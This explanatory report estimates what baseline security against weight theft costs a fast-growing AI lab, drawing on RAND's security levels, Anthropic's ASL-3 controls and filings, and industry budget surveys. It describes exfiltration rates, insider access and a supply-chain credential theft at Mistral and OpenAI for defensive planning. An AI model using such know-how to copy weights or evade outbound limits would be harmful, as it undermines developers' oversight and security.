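# What baseline security costs a fast-growing AI lab in money, staff and researcher time

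## What a criminal-resistant baseline is and how a lab pays for it

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. A criminal-resistant baseline is the level of security at which opportunistic professionals and most organized criminal groups fail to steal a lab's model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Training is very expensive, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers without the developer's permission. The baseline does not stop a state that singles out the lab, or an employee who already has access to the weights. To maintain it, a lab spends money on tools, services and security staff, and its other employees lose working time to security controls.

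### Why criminals would want the weights, or the systems around them

Model weights attract thieves because they cost far more to make than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but needs computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and knowledge of its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights. He can also remove the developer's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres and weights.

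Stolen weights are probably harder to sell than stolen card numbers, since few buyers own the hardware to run a model that fills terabytes. An intruder can instead extort the lab, which requires no buyer and works with whatever they reach, so the systems around the weights matter as much to a criminal as the weights do.

In May 2026, according to the Russian trade-press report *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (CNews, 2026), a group called TeamPCP offered nearly 450 code repositories of the French developer Mistral AI for $25,000 and threatened to publish them if nobody paid. The attackers had hidden credential-stealing code in hundreds of open-source software packages. One Mistral developer's device picked it up, and the attackers took about 5 gigabytes. Mistral said that the code did not come from its core repositories and that its hosted services, user data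 and research environments were untouched. The same campaign reached two employees' systems at OpenAI and yielded credentials for some internal repositories. Neither company disclosed any theft of weights. The campaign also hit hundreds of projects unrelated to frontier AI, so both labs lost material to attackers who were targeting software developers in general.

### Five levels of security, and where the baseline sits

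RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level (SL) to match each class. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions and applies them to a lab's research know-how.

| Level | Attackers it should defeat | People | Time | Budget per operation |
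|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists, and capable groups in untargeted or low-priority attacks | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists, and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
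| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

(Insiders at SL3 have far smaller resources than the table gives, but they start with access.)

The criminal-resistant baseline belongs between SL2 and SL3. A lab at SL2 should withstand a lone professional, or a strong gang for which the lab is one of many targets. It should not expect to withstand ten people from that gang working for months on that lab alone. SL3 covers both that attack and insider threats. RAND grouped the two because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, and its SL3 list includes every measure needed for either. A lab that wants only to keep outsiders out can therefore adopt all of SL2 and part of SL3.

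A lab saves less than it might expect by leaving out defences against disloyal employees. An intruder who has taken over a researcher's laptop and login has the researcher's permissions, so many of those defences also protect against hackers. RAND makes the same point about its SL3 measures.

RAND built these benchmarks from interviews with about thirty experts in security, government and AI. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, so the lower end of the baseline is fairly settled. The upper end, SL3, is a matter of judgement, since some experts wanted slightly more and some slightly less. The serious conceptual disputes concerned SL4 and SL5. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much further behind. She stressed that no lab states this publicly.

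### The scope of Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which tied the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models, set a target close to this baseline. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard should leave the company highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights. The standard covered hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. It covered state-sponsored programmes only where they use broad, untargeted techniques.

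Anthropic left out state programmes that target the company specifically, for instance with a newly devised chain of attacks or by compromising an insider. It also left out roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build such chains from zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the vendor. Its stated reason is that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase what these groups can already do. For example, one capability that triggered the standard was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A state weapons programme has its own experts, so such a model would add less to it. This reasoning does not cover the commercial loss if a state does take the weights.

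Excluding some insiders is harder to justify. Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk, which comes from employees who have no access to systems that process weights. It put "sophisticated" insiders out of scope, and defined them as anyone who has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer who can request an hour's access therefore counts as sophisticated, regardless of skill. The argument about harm doesn't apply here either, since a disgruntled engineer could hand the weights to any of the groups in scope. In a footnote, Anthropic gives no separate reason for the exclusion but commits to improving these protections as it prepares for higher levels. The most likely explanation is cost, because stopping a person whose job requires the weights means redesigning the job. The lab also partly controls the size of the gap, since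 the standard leaves out everyone who can request access, whether that is 30 people or 500.

### The controls, and what each one mainly costs

The baseline consists of the following controls, most of which appear in RAND's benchmarks for SL1 to SL3. The main cost given for each is a judgement based on how the control works.

- Single sign-on gives an employee one login for all company systems. A phishing-resistant login adds a hardware key that responds only to the genuine site, so a password typed into a fake page gets the thief nowhere. This costs mainly money, for licences and keys.
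- Managed laptops are machines that the lab owns, encrypts, configures and watches for signs of intrusion. They cost money per machine, and some researchers' time where the lab restricts what people may install. RAND's SL2 also confines weights to servers; Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers at some labs still had weights on their laptops.
- Under least-privilege access, people can reach only what their work requires, and time-limited access expires by itself after some hours or days. Security staff have to define the roles, but the larger cost is researchers' time, because each new project starts with a request and a wait.
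- Secrets management moves the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use out of source code and into a guarded store, from which the lab can replace them quickly after a theft. The attack on Mistral and OpenAI went after exactly such credentials. The cost is mainly the time of security staff and engineers, most of it during the move.
- Patching means installing fixes for known flaws soon after they appear. RAND mentions a breach at LastPass, a maker of password managers, that began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix came out. Patching takes security staff time, plus some from researchers whenever an update breaks an experiment.
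- Logging records who touched which system, and round-the-clock response means that a qualified person reads the alarms at any hour. One seat filled for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so at least five with holidays and illness. The cost is security staff, or money if the lab hires an outside monitoring firm.
- Limits on outbound data restrict where company systems may send files and how much. They suit weights unusually well because the file is so large: a terabyte takes about 22 hours to leave at 100 megabits per second, and about three months at one megabit per second. Researchers pay for this control, since they constantly move datasets, code and results about.
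- Approval by two people means that no single person, and no single stolen account, can open the weights. It costs researchers' time, twice over for each request.
- In outside testing, hired specialists try to break in. RAND's SL2 requires external reviews, and its SL3 an elite team with substantial funding and access to design documents and code. The cost is money for the test, then staff time to repair what the testers find.

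A lab needs every measure on this list. RAND catalogued 38 ways to attack weights and warned that strong defences against one category of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. For example, protecting one copy of the weights does not help if an attacker can steal a forgotten copy from an unmonitored server.

Two of the controls also have stronger, more disputed versions. RAND introduces hardware-enforced limits on data output only at SL4, and its experts argued heatedly about rate limits, with some calling them very useful and nearly painless and others calling them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorized access to the weights. Some considered weights insecure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unfeasible. RAND's solution is a software interface that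 lets researchers run or adjust a model without being able to copy the weights. This saves researchers' time but requires engineers to build the interface and then maintain it.

The baseline stops at about the point where security starts to interfere with researchers' work. The controls that burden researchers most are those closest to the weights, and these are mostly at SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found the same pattern in their security levels for research know-how, where the first two levels impose minimal burden and the third imposes noticeable constraints.

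### Kinds of cost

Some of these costs are one-time, such as moving secrets into a store, replacing personal laptops or rebuilding a cluster so that weights sit in one guarded place. Others, such as licences, salaries, monitoring and repeated tests, continue for as long as the lab exists. If a lab budgets only for the one-time projects, it will have nobody to run the tools it buys.

The whole yearly cost can be written as a sum:

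whole cost = security staff × loaded cost + tools and services + friction × other staff × loaded cost + one-off costs ÷ years of use

Loaded cost is an employee's total annual cost, including pay, stock, benefits and overhead, and it may differ between the two groups of staff. Friction is the share of working time that controls take from people outside security. It is easy to leave out because the lab is never billed for it. Fifteen minutes of an eight-hour day is about 3% of working time, which across 400 researchers equals the time of more than twelve full-time researchers.

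The extra cost is the whole cost minus what the lab would have spent on security anyway. Any company with business customers needs logins, laptops and some sort of audit before those customers will sign. A lab that rents its computing from a large cloud provider already pays for guarded data centres through its rent. Many of RAND's experts believed that organizations of all kinds already had many of the listed measures in place, especially at the lower levels. For a lab with paying customers, then, little of SL2 is an extra cost, while two-person approval, outbound limits and a stronger testing programme are nearly all extra. A young research lab without customers has bought less of this already, so its extra cost for the same baseline is closer to the whole cost.

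A founder can use the whole cost to set a budget, but the extra cost is the right figure for judging whether security puts a lab at a disadvantage against a rival that does the ordinary minimum.

### What fast growth changes

A lab that hires rapidly keeps outgrowing its security plans. If its staff doubles every year and a new access system takes six months to introduce, 29% of employees will have joined since the project began by the time the system works, with laptops, accounts and habits that the plan did not foresee. Anthropic expected its standard to require roughly 5–10% of employees in security and related work, an estimate that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) called vague. To hold any such percentage constant, a lab growing this fast has to double its security team every year, so at any moment about half of the team has joined within the past year.

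A growing lab adds systems as well as people. A new cluster or a second cloud provider usually means another copy of the weights under another organization's security controls, so Anthropic required its criteria to hold in partners' environments too. RAND advises organizations to finish one level before they invest in the next. But fast-growing labs are nearly always short of time, and RAND allows that a lab in that position may have to start the slow items of a higher level early.

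Growth also makes the usual measures of security spending less reliable. Companies often compare that spending with their information technology budget or revenue, but at a frontier lab, computing for training and running models costs far more than everything else. Suppose a hypothetical lab spends $2 billion on computing and $400 million on everything else, including $20 million on security. Security is 0.8% of the total budget but 5% of the budget without computing, so the same programme can look negligent by the first measure and respectable by the second. The need for security staff grows with the number of employees, kinds of system and copies of the weights, but more computing does not by itself require proportionally more security staff, because many identical machines can share one set of controls.

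### Which shortage binds

A lab may be short of several things at once, but one shortage, the binding constraint, usually matters most. Relieving it would raise security the most, while relieving the others would change little. If round-the-clock response needs five people and the lab has found three, some nights will go uncovered even if the lab doubles its tool budget. The binding constraint can differ between labs and can change as a lab grows. It could be money, skilled people, friction or organizational will, meaning how ready leaders are to rank security above speed, enforce it and accept the friction. Each of these constraints would leave different evidence.

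If a lack of money is what limits a lab's security, the lab would have the free controls in place but lack those it has to buy, such as outside tests and monitoring contracts. Its security would improve soon after a funding round, and organizations with more money per employee would suffer fewer basic breaches.

A shortage of skilled people has different outward signs. The lab has approved security posts it cannot fill, pay for security engineers rises, and no one reads the alarms from the tools it has bought. The gaps would probably be in patching and night-time response, and labs that contract the work out would probably do better than labs that insist on hiring.

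If friction were the main obstacle, the lab would fully implement the controls that researchers hardly notice, while time-limited access, outbound limits and two-person approval would exist on paper but have long lists of exemptions. The measured loss of working time would be large, and a better interface to the weights would improve security more than a bigger budget would.

A lab's lack of will shows when it is missing even inexpensive, easily staffed and barely noticeable controls that it could adopt right away. It then closes the gaps within weeks of a breach or a large customer's ultimatum, without having gained money or staff. RAND treats will partly as a control in its own right. Its SL2 benchmark includes management promoting a security mindset, but it doesn't call for a security team with the power to refuse compromises until SL4.

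These explanations overlap, and two pairs are easy to confuse. A security chief whose budget request fails will report a shortage of money, even at a lab that spends billions on computing, so the test of a real shortage is the lab's whole budget rather than the security team's. Leaders who reject a control because it would slow research may be right about the delay or may simply not want the control, and only measuring the time lost can show which. If the lab refuses a control that would take a few minutes a week, lost research time is not the reason. Money can also relieve a shortage of staff, though slowly, because higher pay attracts engineers from other companies long before it leads more people to become engineers.

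## Surveys of what companies spend on security and how many people they employ

The extra cost of a criminal-resistant baseline depends on what a lab would have spent on security anyway, and surveys of ordinary companies give a rough idea of that amount. Much of the public data comes from an annual survey by IANS, which sells research and advice to security chiefs, and Artico Search, which recruits them.

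### The IANS and Artico surveys

IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* surveyed 587 security chiefs about their budgets and teams between April and August 2025. They reported their own figures, could skip questions, and received a free copy of the results but no payment. About 88% worked in the United States. Technology companies and financial firms each made up 21% of the sample, and just over a quarter of the companies had revenue of $400 million or less.

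Security averaged 10.9% of the IT budget and 0.69% of revenue. The IT share had risen from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024 before falling, while the revenue share was unchanged from 2024. Staff accounted for 39% of the security budget, software for 29% and outsourcing for 12%. Security budgets grew by 4%, half the previous year's rate, and security teams grew by 7%. Only 11% of the security chiefs surveyed said their teams were adequately staffed.

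IANS and Artico published the next edition of their survey in September 2026, with more than 500 respondents. *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported average budget growth of 5%. Budgets rose at 45% of organizations, stayed flat at 45% and fell at 10%. Software had jumped to 35% of the security budget, two percentage points less than staff.

Infosecurity Magazine broke the 2026 results down by ownership. Among companies backed by venture capital, 71% raised their security budgets, most often by more than 10%, compared with 52% of listed companies. The overall figure was 45%, so increases must have been much rarer at organizations with other kinds of owner. IANS concluded that budget growth depends most on ownership, which affects how willing a company is to invest in security, and financial performance, which determines whether it has the money. A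 fast-growing AI lab probably has most in common with the venture-backed group, but if its staff doubles in a year, a 10% rise in its security budget still means 45% less per employee.

Neither account of the 2026 edition gives a new ratio of security spending to IT spending or revenue, but *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports average budgets of about $1 million a year at companies with revenue of up to $100 million, and more than $30 million at companies above $10 billion. That is at least 1% of revenue for the smaller companies, but about 0.3% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. A small company that budgets by the 0.69% average would therefore spend less than its peers.

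This is likely because part of the cost of security is fixed. A $1 million budget with 37% for staff pays for about two people at $185,000 each. Watching the alarms around the clock takes at least five people, so a company of this size has to hire an outside monitoring firm or go without monitoring at night.

### Why surveys disagree about security's share of IT spending

RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026) puts security at 5.8% of IT spending, about half of IANS's figure, but at 0.75% of revenue, slightly above IANS's figure. RH-ISAC, through which retailers, hotels and restaurants share information about threats, ran the survey with IANS from mid-December 2025 and received 201 responses, nearly all from its own members.

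Part of the gap comes from how RH-ISAC calculated its average. Respondents chose brackets, such as 4–5% or 8–10%, and RH-ISAC averaged the midpoints. The top bracket, above 10%, has no midpoint, so RH-ISAC left out the 19% of respondents who chose it. If we guess that those companies spend 15% on average, including them raises the overall average from 5.8% to about 7.5%. They would have to average about 33% to bring it up to 10.9%, which is hard to believe.

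The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in industry. Technology and finance make up 42% of IANS's sample, and a break-in at such a company can directly threaten its product or its customers' money. Company size is a weaker explanation. *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget With No End in Sight* (2025), from the research and consulting firm Avasant, describes size as having little influence on security's share of IT operating costs. Avasant puts that share at about 7%, up from about 2% a decade ago. A full count would be higher, because Avasant excludes the current year's capital spending on security.

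RH-ISAC's averages are also inconsistent with each other. Its respondents spent an average of 3.9% of revenue on IT and 0.75% on security, which would make security 19% of IT spending rather than the reported average of 5.8%. RH-ISAC attributes this to the missing top bracket and to respondents who estimated their answers, and warns readers not to treat the figures as exact. The medians are more consistent. The median company spends about 3% of revenue on IT and between 0% and 0.5% on security. At the midpoint of that range, 0.25%, security would be about 8% of IT spending, close to the median answer of 6–7%.

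Ordinary companies seem to spend 6% to 11% of their IT budgets on security, with technology and financial companies nearer the top of that range.

### Security staff per employee and per developer

Staff counts would be more useful to a lab than budget ratios, but current public figures are scarce. Security Magazine reported one security employee for every 93 employees, but that figure is from 2021 and covers corporate security departments, which include uniformed guards.

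RH-ISAC published the sizes of IT and security teams, including contractors. At companies with revenue of $2–10 billion, the median IT team has 100–249 people and the median security team has 15–25. The midpoints of those ranges give about one security person for every nine IT staff, and the same method gives about one for every ten at companies with revenue of $10–25 billion. The ranges are wide, so these ratios could easily be off by half.

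A rough share of all employees follows from the budget figures:

security staff share = security's share of revenue × staff's share of the security budget × revenue per employee ÷ loaded cost of a security employee

With IANS's 2025 averages, the first two terms come to 0.27% of revenue. If a company earns $400,000 per employee and each security employee costs it $200,000 a year, security staff make up about 0.5% of its workforce, or one person in 190. For a technology company with $1 million of revenue per employee and a loaded cost of $300,000 per security employee, the share is about 0.9%, or one in 110. These revenue and pay figures are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out outsourced work. If the technology company's outsourcing budget were also spent entirely on people at the same cost, the share would still reach only about 1.2%. Anthropic's estimate of 5–10% is at least four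 times as high, though it also covers work related to security.

A ratio of security staff to software developers is harder to obtain because the public reports from IANS and RH-ISAC contain no count of developers. The nearest figures are for spending on tools. In IANS's 2025 survey, application security took 9% of the security software budget and product security 6%, together about 4% of all security spending. These figures cover only licences, so they don't show how many engineers review other engineers' code.

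### Weaknesses of budget ratios as a guide

These surveys record what companies spend, which may be more or less than it takes to stop criminals. RH-ISAC's data allow a weak test of whether spending more improves security. Between 2024 and 2025, average security spending at its respondents' companies rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue, but the companies' average ratings of their own security programmes did not change. They rated themselves from 1 to 5 against a widely used framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The extra money may still have improved security, since the ratings are subjective, the sample grew from 172 to 201 organizations, and new tools take time to work. But the data don't support the idea that spending a certain percentage of revenue gives a company a certain level of protection.

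The reasons companies give for budget increases support the same conclusion. Among RH-ISAC's respondents, 37% attributed an expected change to company growth, the most common reason, and 7% to an incident or breach. In IANS's 2026 edition, 48% of those whose budgets grew cited increased business or operational risk, so judgements about threats also affect budgets. Only 3% gave a major breach in their industry as the main reason.

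The benchmarks are also somewhat circular, because IANS recommends that security chiefs use them to support their budget requests. If many companies set their budgets by the average, the average partly reflects earlier averages and could stay too low for years without anyone noticing.

Another problem is that the answers are self-reported, and surveys that ask about the same thing can get different results. IANS found that 45% of organizations raised their security budgets in 2026. CyberEdge Group's *Four in Five IT Security Pros Believe AI May Cost Them Their Jobs* (2026) reports a share of 90%, based on a survey of 1,200 security professionals, although average growth was a similar 5.6%. The consultancy BCG surveyed 302 security leaders in March 2026 and found growth of about 11–12%.

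Figures for large increases vary even more. Tarre (2026), in *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list*, reported that 74% of 750 IT decision-makers expected double-digit growth in 2026, in a survey commissioned by the security vendor Exabeam. The research firm ETR (2026) surveyed 517 security-focused technology leaders and found that 26% planned increases of 10% or more. The gap is too wide to be due to chance. The two groups differ in who they are and where they work, and a vendor has an interest in showing its customers that other companies are buying. IANS and Artico have an interest too, since they sell to security chiefs, but their growth figures are among the lowest.

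Even an honest survey answer depends on what a company counts as its security budget. One retail security chief reported to RH-ISAC saving money by moving some work, such as compliance assessments, into other departments' budgets. This lowered the company's security ratio, although the work continued.

For AI labs, the most serious weakness of these surveys is that they measure security spending as a share of IT spending. IANS's average share fell by a full percentage point in 2025 even though security budgets grew. A company that matched both averages would have increased its IT spending by about 14%, so its security would look weaker by this measure despite the larger budget. *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), IANS's summary of responses from 355 security chiefs at companies with revenue above $1 billion, attributes the drop to AI and other infrastructure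 taking a disproportionate share of new IT money.

At ordinary companies this shifts the ratio by about a percentage point, but at a lab, where most of the "IT" is computing for models, it makes the ratio meaningless. For the hypothetical lab with $2 billion of computing and $400 million of other costs, 10.9% could be $262 million or at most $44 million, depending on whether computing counts as IT. Revenue is also a poor base for a young lab, which may have almost none.

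### What complaints of understaffing show

A security chief who reports too few staff may lack money or candidates, or may work for leaders who put other things first. In the 2025 IANS survey, 53% of respondents described their teams as somewhat or significantly understaffed and another 37% as stretched thin, so the complaint is common but milder than the 11% figure suggests.

The complaint is also more common in small teams. Security chiefs described 72% of teams with fewer than ten people as understaffed, compared with 19% of teams with 100 or more. Yet only 22% of chiefs with the largest teams called them adequately staffed. Some would probably say the same however many people they had, and their responsibilities keep growing. In IANS's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (2026), 52% of 662 security chiefs described the scope of their job as no longer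 fully manageable.

If candidates were the main shortage, hiring would not depend much on budgets. IANS's figures show that the two slowed together:

| Year | Average budget growth | Average growth in team size | Chiefs whose teams grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16% | 25% | 57% |
| 2022 | 17% | 31% | 67% |
| 2023 | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| 2024 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| 2025 | 4% | 7% | 45% |

Companies probably opened fewer posts for security engineers after 2022. The supply of engineers is unlikely to have collapsed. A count of approved but unfilled posts would settle this, but the public report does not include one.

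Lack of money doesn't fully explain this either, because many companies had money and spent it on other things. In 2025, 47% of security chiefs told IANS that revenue had grown faster than their budget, and 21% said the reverse. Steve Martano, a partner at Artico, said that security chiefs have budget for tools but not for more staff, so they don't have enough people to use the tools fully.

The 2026 figures fit his remark. If a typical company's security budget grew by 5%, the shift in shares implies that it spent about 27% more on security software and no more on staff. This is a rough estimate, since different companies may have answered each year. Still, companies that can pay for that much new software could have hired some people instead. They may have chosen software because it is easier to cancel a licence than to dismiss an employee.

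RH-ISAC's respondents ranked the obstacles more directly. Asked for their main challenges in carrying out their plans for 2026, 70% named competition between security and other IT priorities, 68% named budget constraints, 49% the speed of business requirements and 34% a lack of qualified people. At companies with revenue above $25 billion, the share naming priorities rose to 83%, while the share naming budgets was 61%. If a shortage of money lay behind the conflicts over priorities, they should be less common at the richest companies. (Only about 26 companies of that size took part, so the 83% could be well off.)

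Reporting lines may contribute to these conflicts. In IANS's survey of 662 security chiefs, 64% reported to IT leadership, so the executive who decides on a security request often also runs the projects that compete with it.

In CyberEdge Group's survey, by contrast, the top obstacle was "lack of skilled personnel", which suggests a shortage of candidates. The results may differ because CyberEdge surveyed security professionals in general, and an analyst can see that a team is short-staffed without knowing whether anyone approved the posts. The security chiefs in RH-ISAC's survey are more likely to know, so their ranking deserves more weight on this question, although they may also prefer to blame other departments.

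IANS (2026) also asked 113 security chiefs how confident they were about managing AI risk over the next two years. Of the optimists, 80% said senior leaders had a fair or good understanding of the risk, compared with 48% of the pessimists. IANS concluded that clear ownership and capacity, rather than additional spending, set the optimists apart. But 81% of the optimists controlled the AI security budget, compared with 50% of the pessimists, so control over spending also seems to matter. The survey measured confidence, which may have little to do with how well these companies would withstand an attack.

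The evidence favours priority as the main explanation at large companies, but the causes are harder to separate at small ones. Among RH-ISAC's respondents with revenue below $2 billion, 69% named priorities, 68% named budgets and 42% named a lack of qualified people. At larger companies, 27–31% named a lack of qualified people. Small teams need people who can cover several security specialisms, and such people are presumably rarer and more expensive. A young AI lab has the same need, though it can probably pay more than a retailer of its size.

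## What AI developers have disclosed about security staff, spending and delays

Retailers and banks are a poor model for a company whose most valuable asset is a file, so a lab planning its security needs figures from other labs. Anthropic has published the percentage of its staff who work on security, a description of the controls those staff built and the length of a training delay. It also published a set of accounts as part of its 2026 stock market listing.

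### Security staff at Anthropic

In its 2025 scaling policy, Anthropic expected the ASL-3 Security Standard to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work in security and security-adjacent roles. It activated the standard in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), 5.2% of employees worked in such roles at the time.

Anthropic did not list the roles that count as security-adjacent, so it is unclear how many of these employees were security engineers. A narrow count would cover the people who design, run and test controls, while a broad one could add the IT staff who manage laptops, the infrastructure engineers who build access systems and the compliance staff who collect evidence for auditors. Anthropic described the requirement as employees "dedicated to security" but counted the adjacent roles towards it. The definition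 matters because the result was close to the lower limit. In a company of 1,000 people, three employees make the difference between 4.9% and 5.2%.

The figure also covers more than the protection of weights. Anthropic's security programme includes customer data, cloud infrastructure and other intellectual property, which any software company with business customers has to protect. Some of the work is aimed at spies as well as thieves. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that it would sweep its offices for hidden listening devices, which few criminal gangs plant, and build an in-house security team. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported in 2025 that the team was in place.

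On the other hand, the 5.2% leaves out people who do security work without holding a security job, such as a researcher who approves a colleague's request for access. It also leaves out staff at the companies that host Anthropic's models. Anthropic requires these partners to apply equivalent controls, including access approval, code review by several people and protection against insiders, and it presumably pays for some of that work through its hosting bills.

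As an estimate of what the baseline needs, 5.2% is probably too high for a lab that only wants to keep criminals away from its weights, but probably too low as a measure of all the labour involved. A broad definition alone is unlikely to explain why the figure is several times the share that the surveys imply for ordinary companies.

The 5–10% range dates from 2025. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, moved away from fixed safety levels towards published risk reports and safety roadmaps. The range is therefore best read as Anthropic's judgement at the time of what ASL-3 required, rather than a current commitment.

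### What Anthropic built, and what it cost researchers

Before ASL-3, Anthropic worked to a lower standard, ASL-2, which Anthropic expected to stop most opportunistic attackers. The step up took more than 100 new controls. The company described four of them in some detail:

- It limited the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights.
- Anyone who needs the weights must use a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.
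- Company laptops run only programs on an approved list.
- Changes to the most sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature, and a named team owns each critical part.

Most of the remaining controls were familiar, such as single sign-on, hardware keys, central logging and decoy systems that reveal intruders. Anthropic regarded only the limits on outbound data as unusual. This suggests that a lab buys most of the baseline from the same suppliers as other companies and has to develop only a small part itself.

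Anthropic disclosed almost nothing about how its security controls affect researchers. It gave no figures for hours lost or for money. It commented on speed only for its code-review rules, which it said did not significantly reduce "engineering velocity". It had also found a way to save labour on that control, by having its own model, Claude, help review routine changes. It did not comment on delays for researchers who are waiting for a second person's approval or who need new software that is not on the approved list.

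There is indirect evidence that some of Anthropic's controls got in the way of work. Its listed next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and better tracking of how quickly exceptions are closed. Security teams grant exceptions when a rule would stop someone's work, but every large company grants them, and many have harmless causes, such as an old machine that cannot run the new software.

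The outbound limits were also unfinished. Anthropic called them preliminary and expected the permitted rate to fall "over time" until a thief could hardly copy the weights before someone noticed, so the rate in May 2025 was still too high to give that assurance. A low limit would probably burden researchers more than any other control on the list. At activation, Anthropic had paid for the staff and software but had not yet imposed the full burden on researchers. A lab that copied its staffing level would still face that burden later.

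Setting the limits had the side effect of improving Anthropic's ability to detect intruders, because its engineers first had to find out which data was leaving the company's systems and why. A young lab could map this traffic early, since the work takes security staff time but hardly affects researchers.

Outside auditors also changed the programme. They reviewed the first design before Anthropic had finished building and made suggestions that the company called important. A review at that stage takes little effort compared with replacing a control that hundreds of people already use.

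Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers that block answers about biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) reported. The classifiers prevent misuse by customers but do not protect against theft, so their cost is not part of baseline security. That cost is easier to measure than friction because it appears as computing time on a bill.

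### Security beside the rest of Anthropic's accounts

In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its Nasdaq listing. The company had about 5,300 employees. Its computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026).

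An amendment in November added figures for the third quarter. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for that quarter and $16.29 billion for the six months before it. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026) puts revenue for all of 2025 at $4.6 billion, including about $2.1 billion in the last quarter. Revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was therefore about $35 billion.

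None of these headline figures isolates security. Rules of thumb can only suggest a range, and for a company like this the range is very wide:

| Rule applied to Anthropic | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| 0.69% of 2025 revenue (the IANS average) | $32 million |
| 0.69% of revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 | $244 million |
| 10.9% of computing and infrastructure expense, at the first-half rate (the IANS average for IT) | $1.95 billion |
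| 5–10% of 5,300 employees, at an assumed loaded cost of $1 million each | $265–530 million, for staff only |

The first two rows apply the same rule to periods that end nine months apart, yet the second estimate is almost eight times the first. No security team could expand that quickly, and nothing suggests that the threat grew in proportion to sales. The third row mostly reflects how many chips Anthropic rents. The last row is the most informative because it is based on staff, although the $1 million is a deliberately generous guess and the row leaves out tools and outside services.

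Even the top of that last range, $530 million, would be about 1.5% of revenue and 3% of computing and infrastructure expense. Anthropic could also pay it from savings for a very long time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company had about $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. The share sale in November then raised $81 billion, part of which went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

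Anthropic's third-quarter results show that it will pay more for speed. The company attributed its operating loss of $567 million mainly to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and to $5.0 billion of computing rented under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than in its multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not say how much higher. If the premium was only 10%, Anthropic paid about $450 million extra in the quarter, close to a year's pay for 10% of its workforce at the generous rate above.

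A shortage of money is thus an unlikely explanation for any gap in Anthropic's security in 2026. The first half of 2025, when the company was building ASL-3, is more informative. Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion, spent twice that on computing, and made an operating loss of $2.14 billion, yet it put at least 5% of its staff on security and related work. It could do so because investors covered the losses, so the example applies to other labs with generous backers, but less to a lab that struggles to raise its next round.

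High revenue per employee also helps to explain why a lab can afford so many security staff without spending an unusual share of its revenue on them. Anthropic earned about $6.7 million per employee over the twelve months. If a company with that revenue spent the IANS average of 0.69% of it on security, and 39% of that on staff, it could fill 6% of its posts with security staff costing $300,000 each, or 1.8% at $1 million each.

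### The delayed training run

Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed the pre-training of a new frontier model, the first and largest stage of training, to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property. The delay lasted more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic described a late start, though headlines called it a halt. Unlike stopping a run halfway, postponing the start leaves no half-trained model waiting and keeps the computers free for other work.

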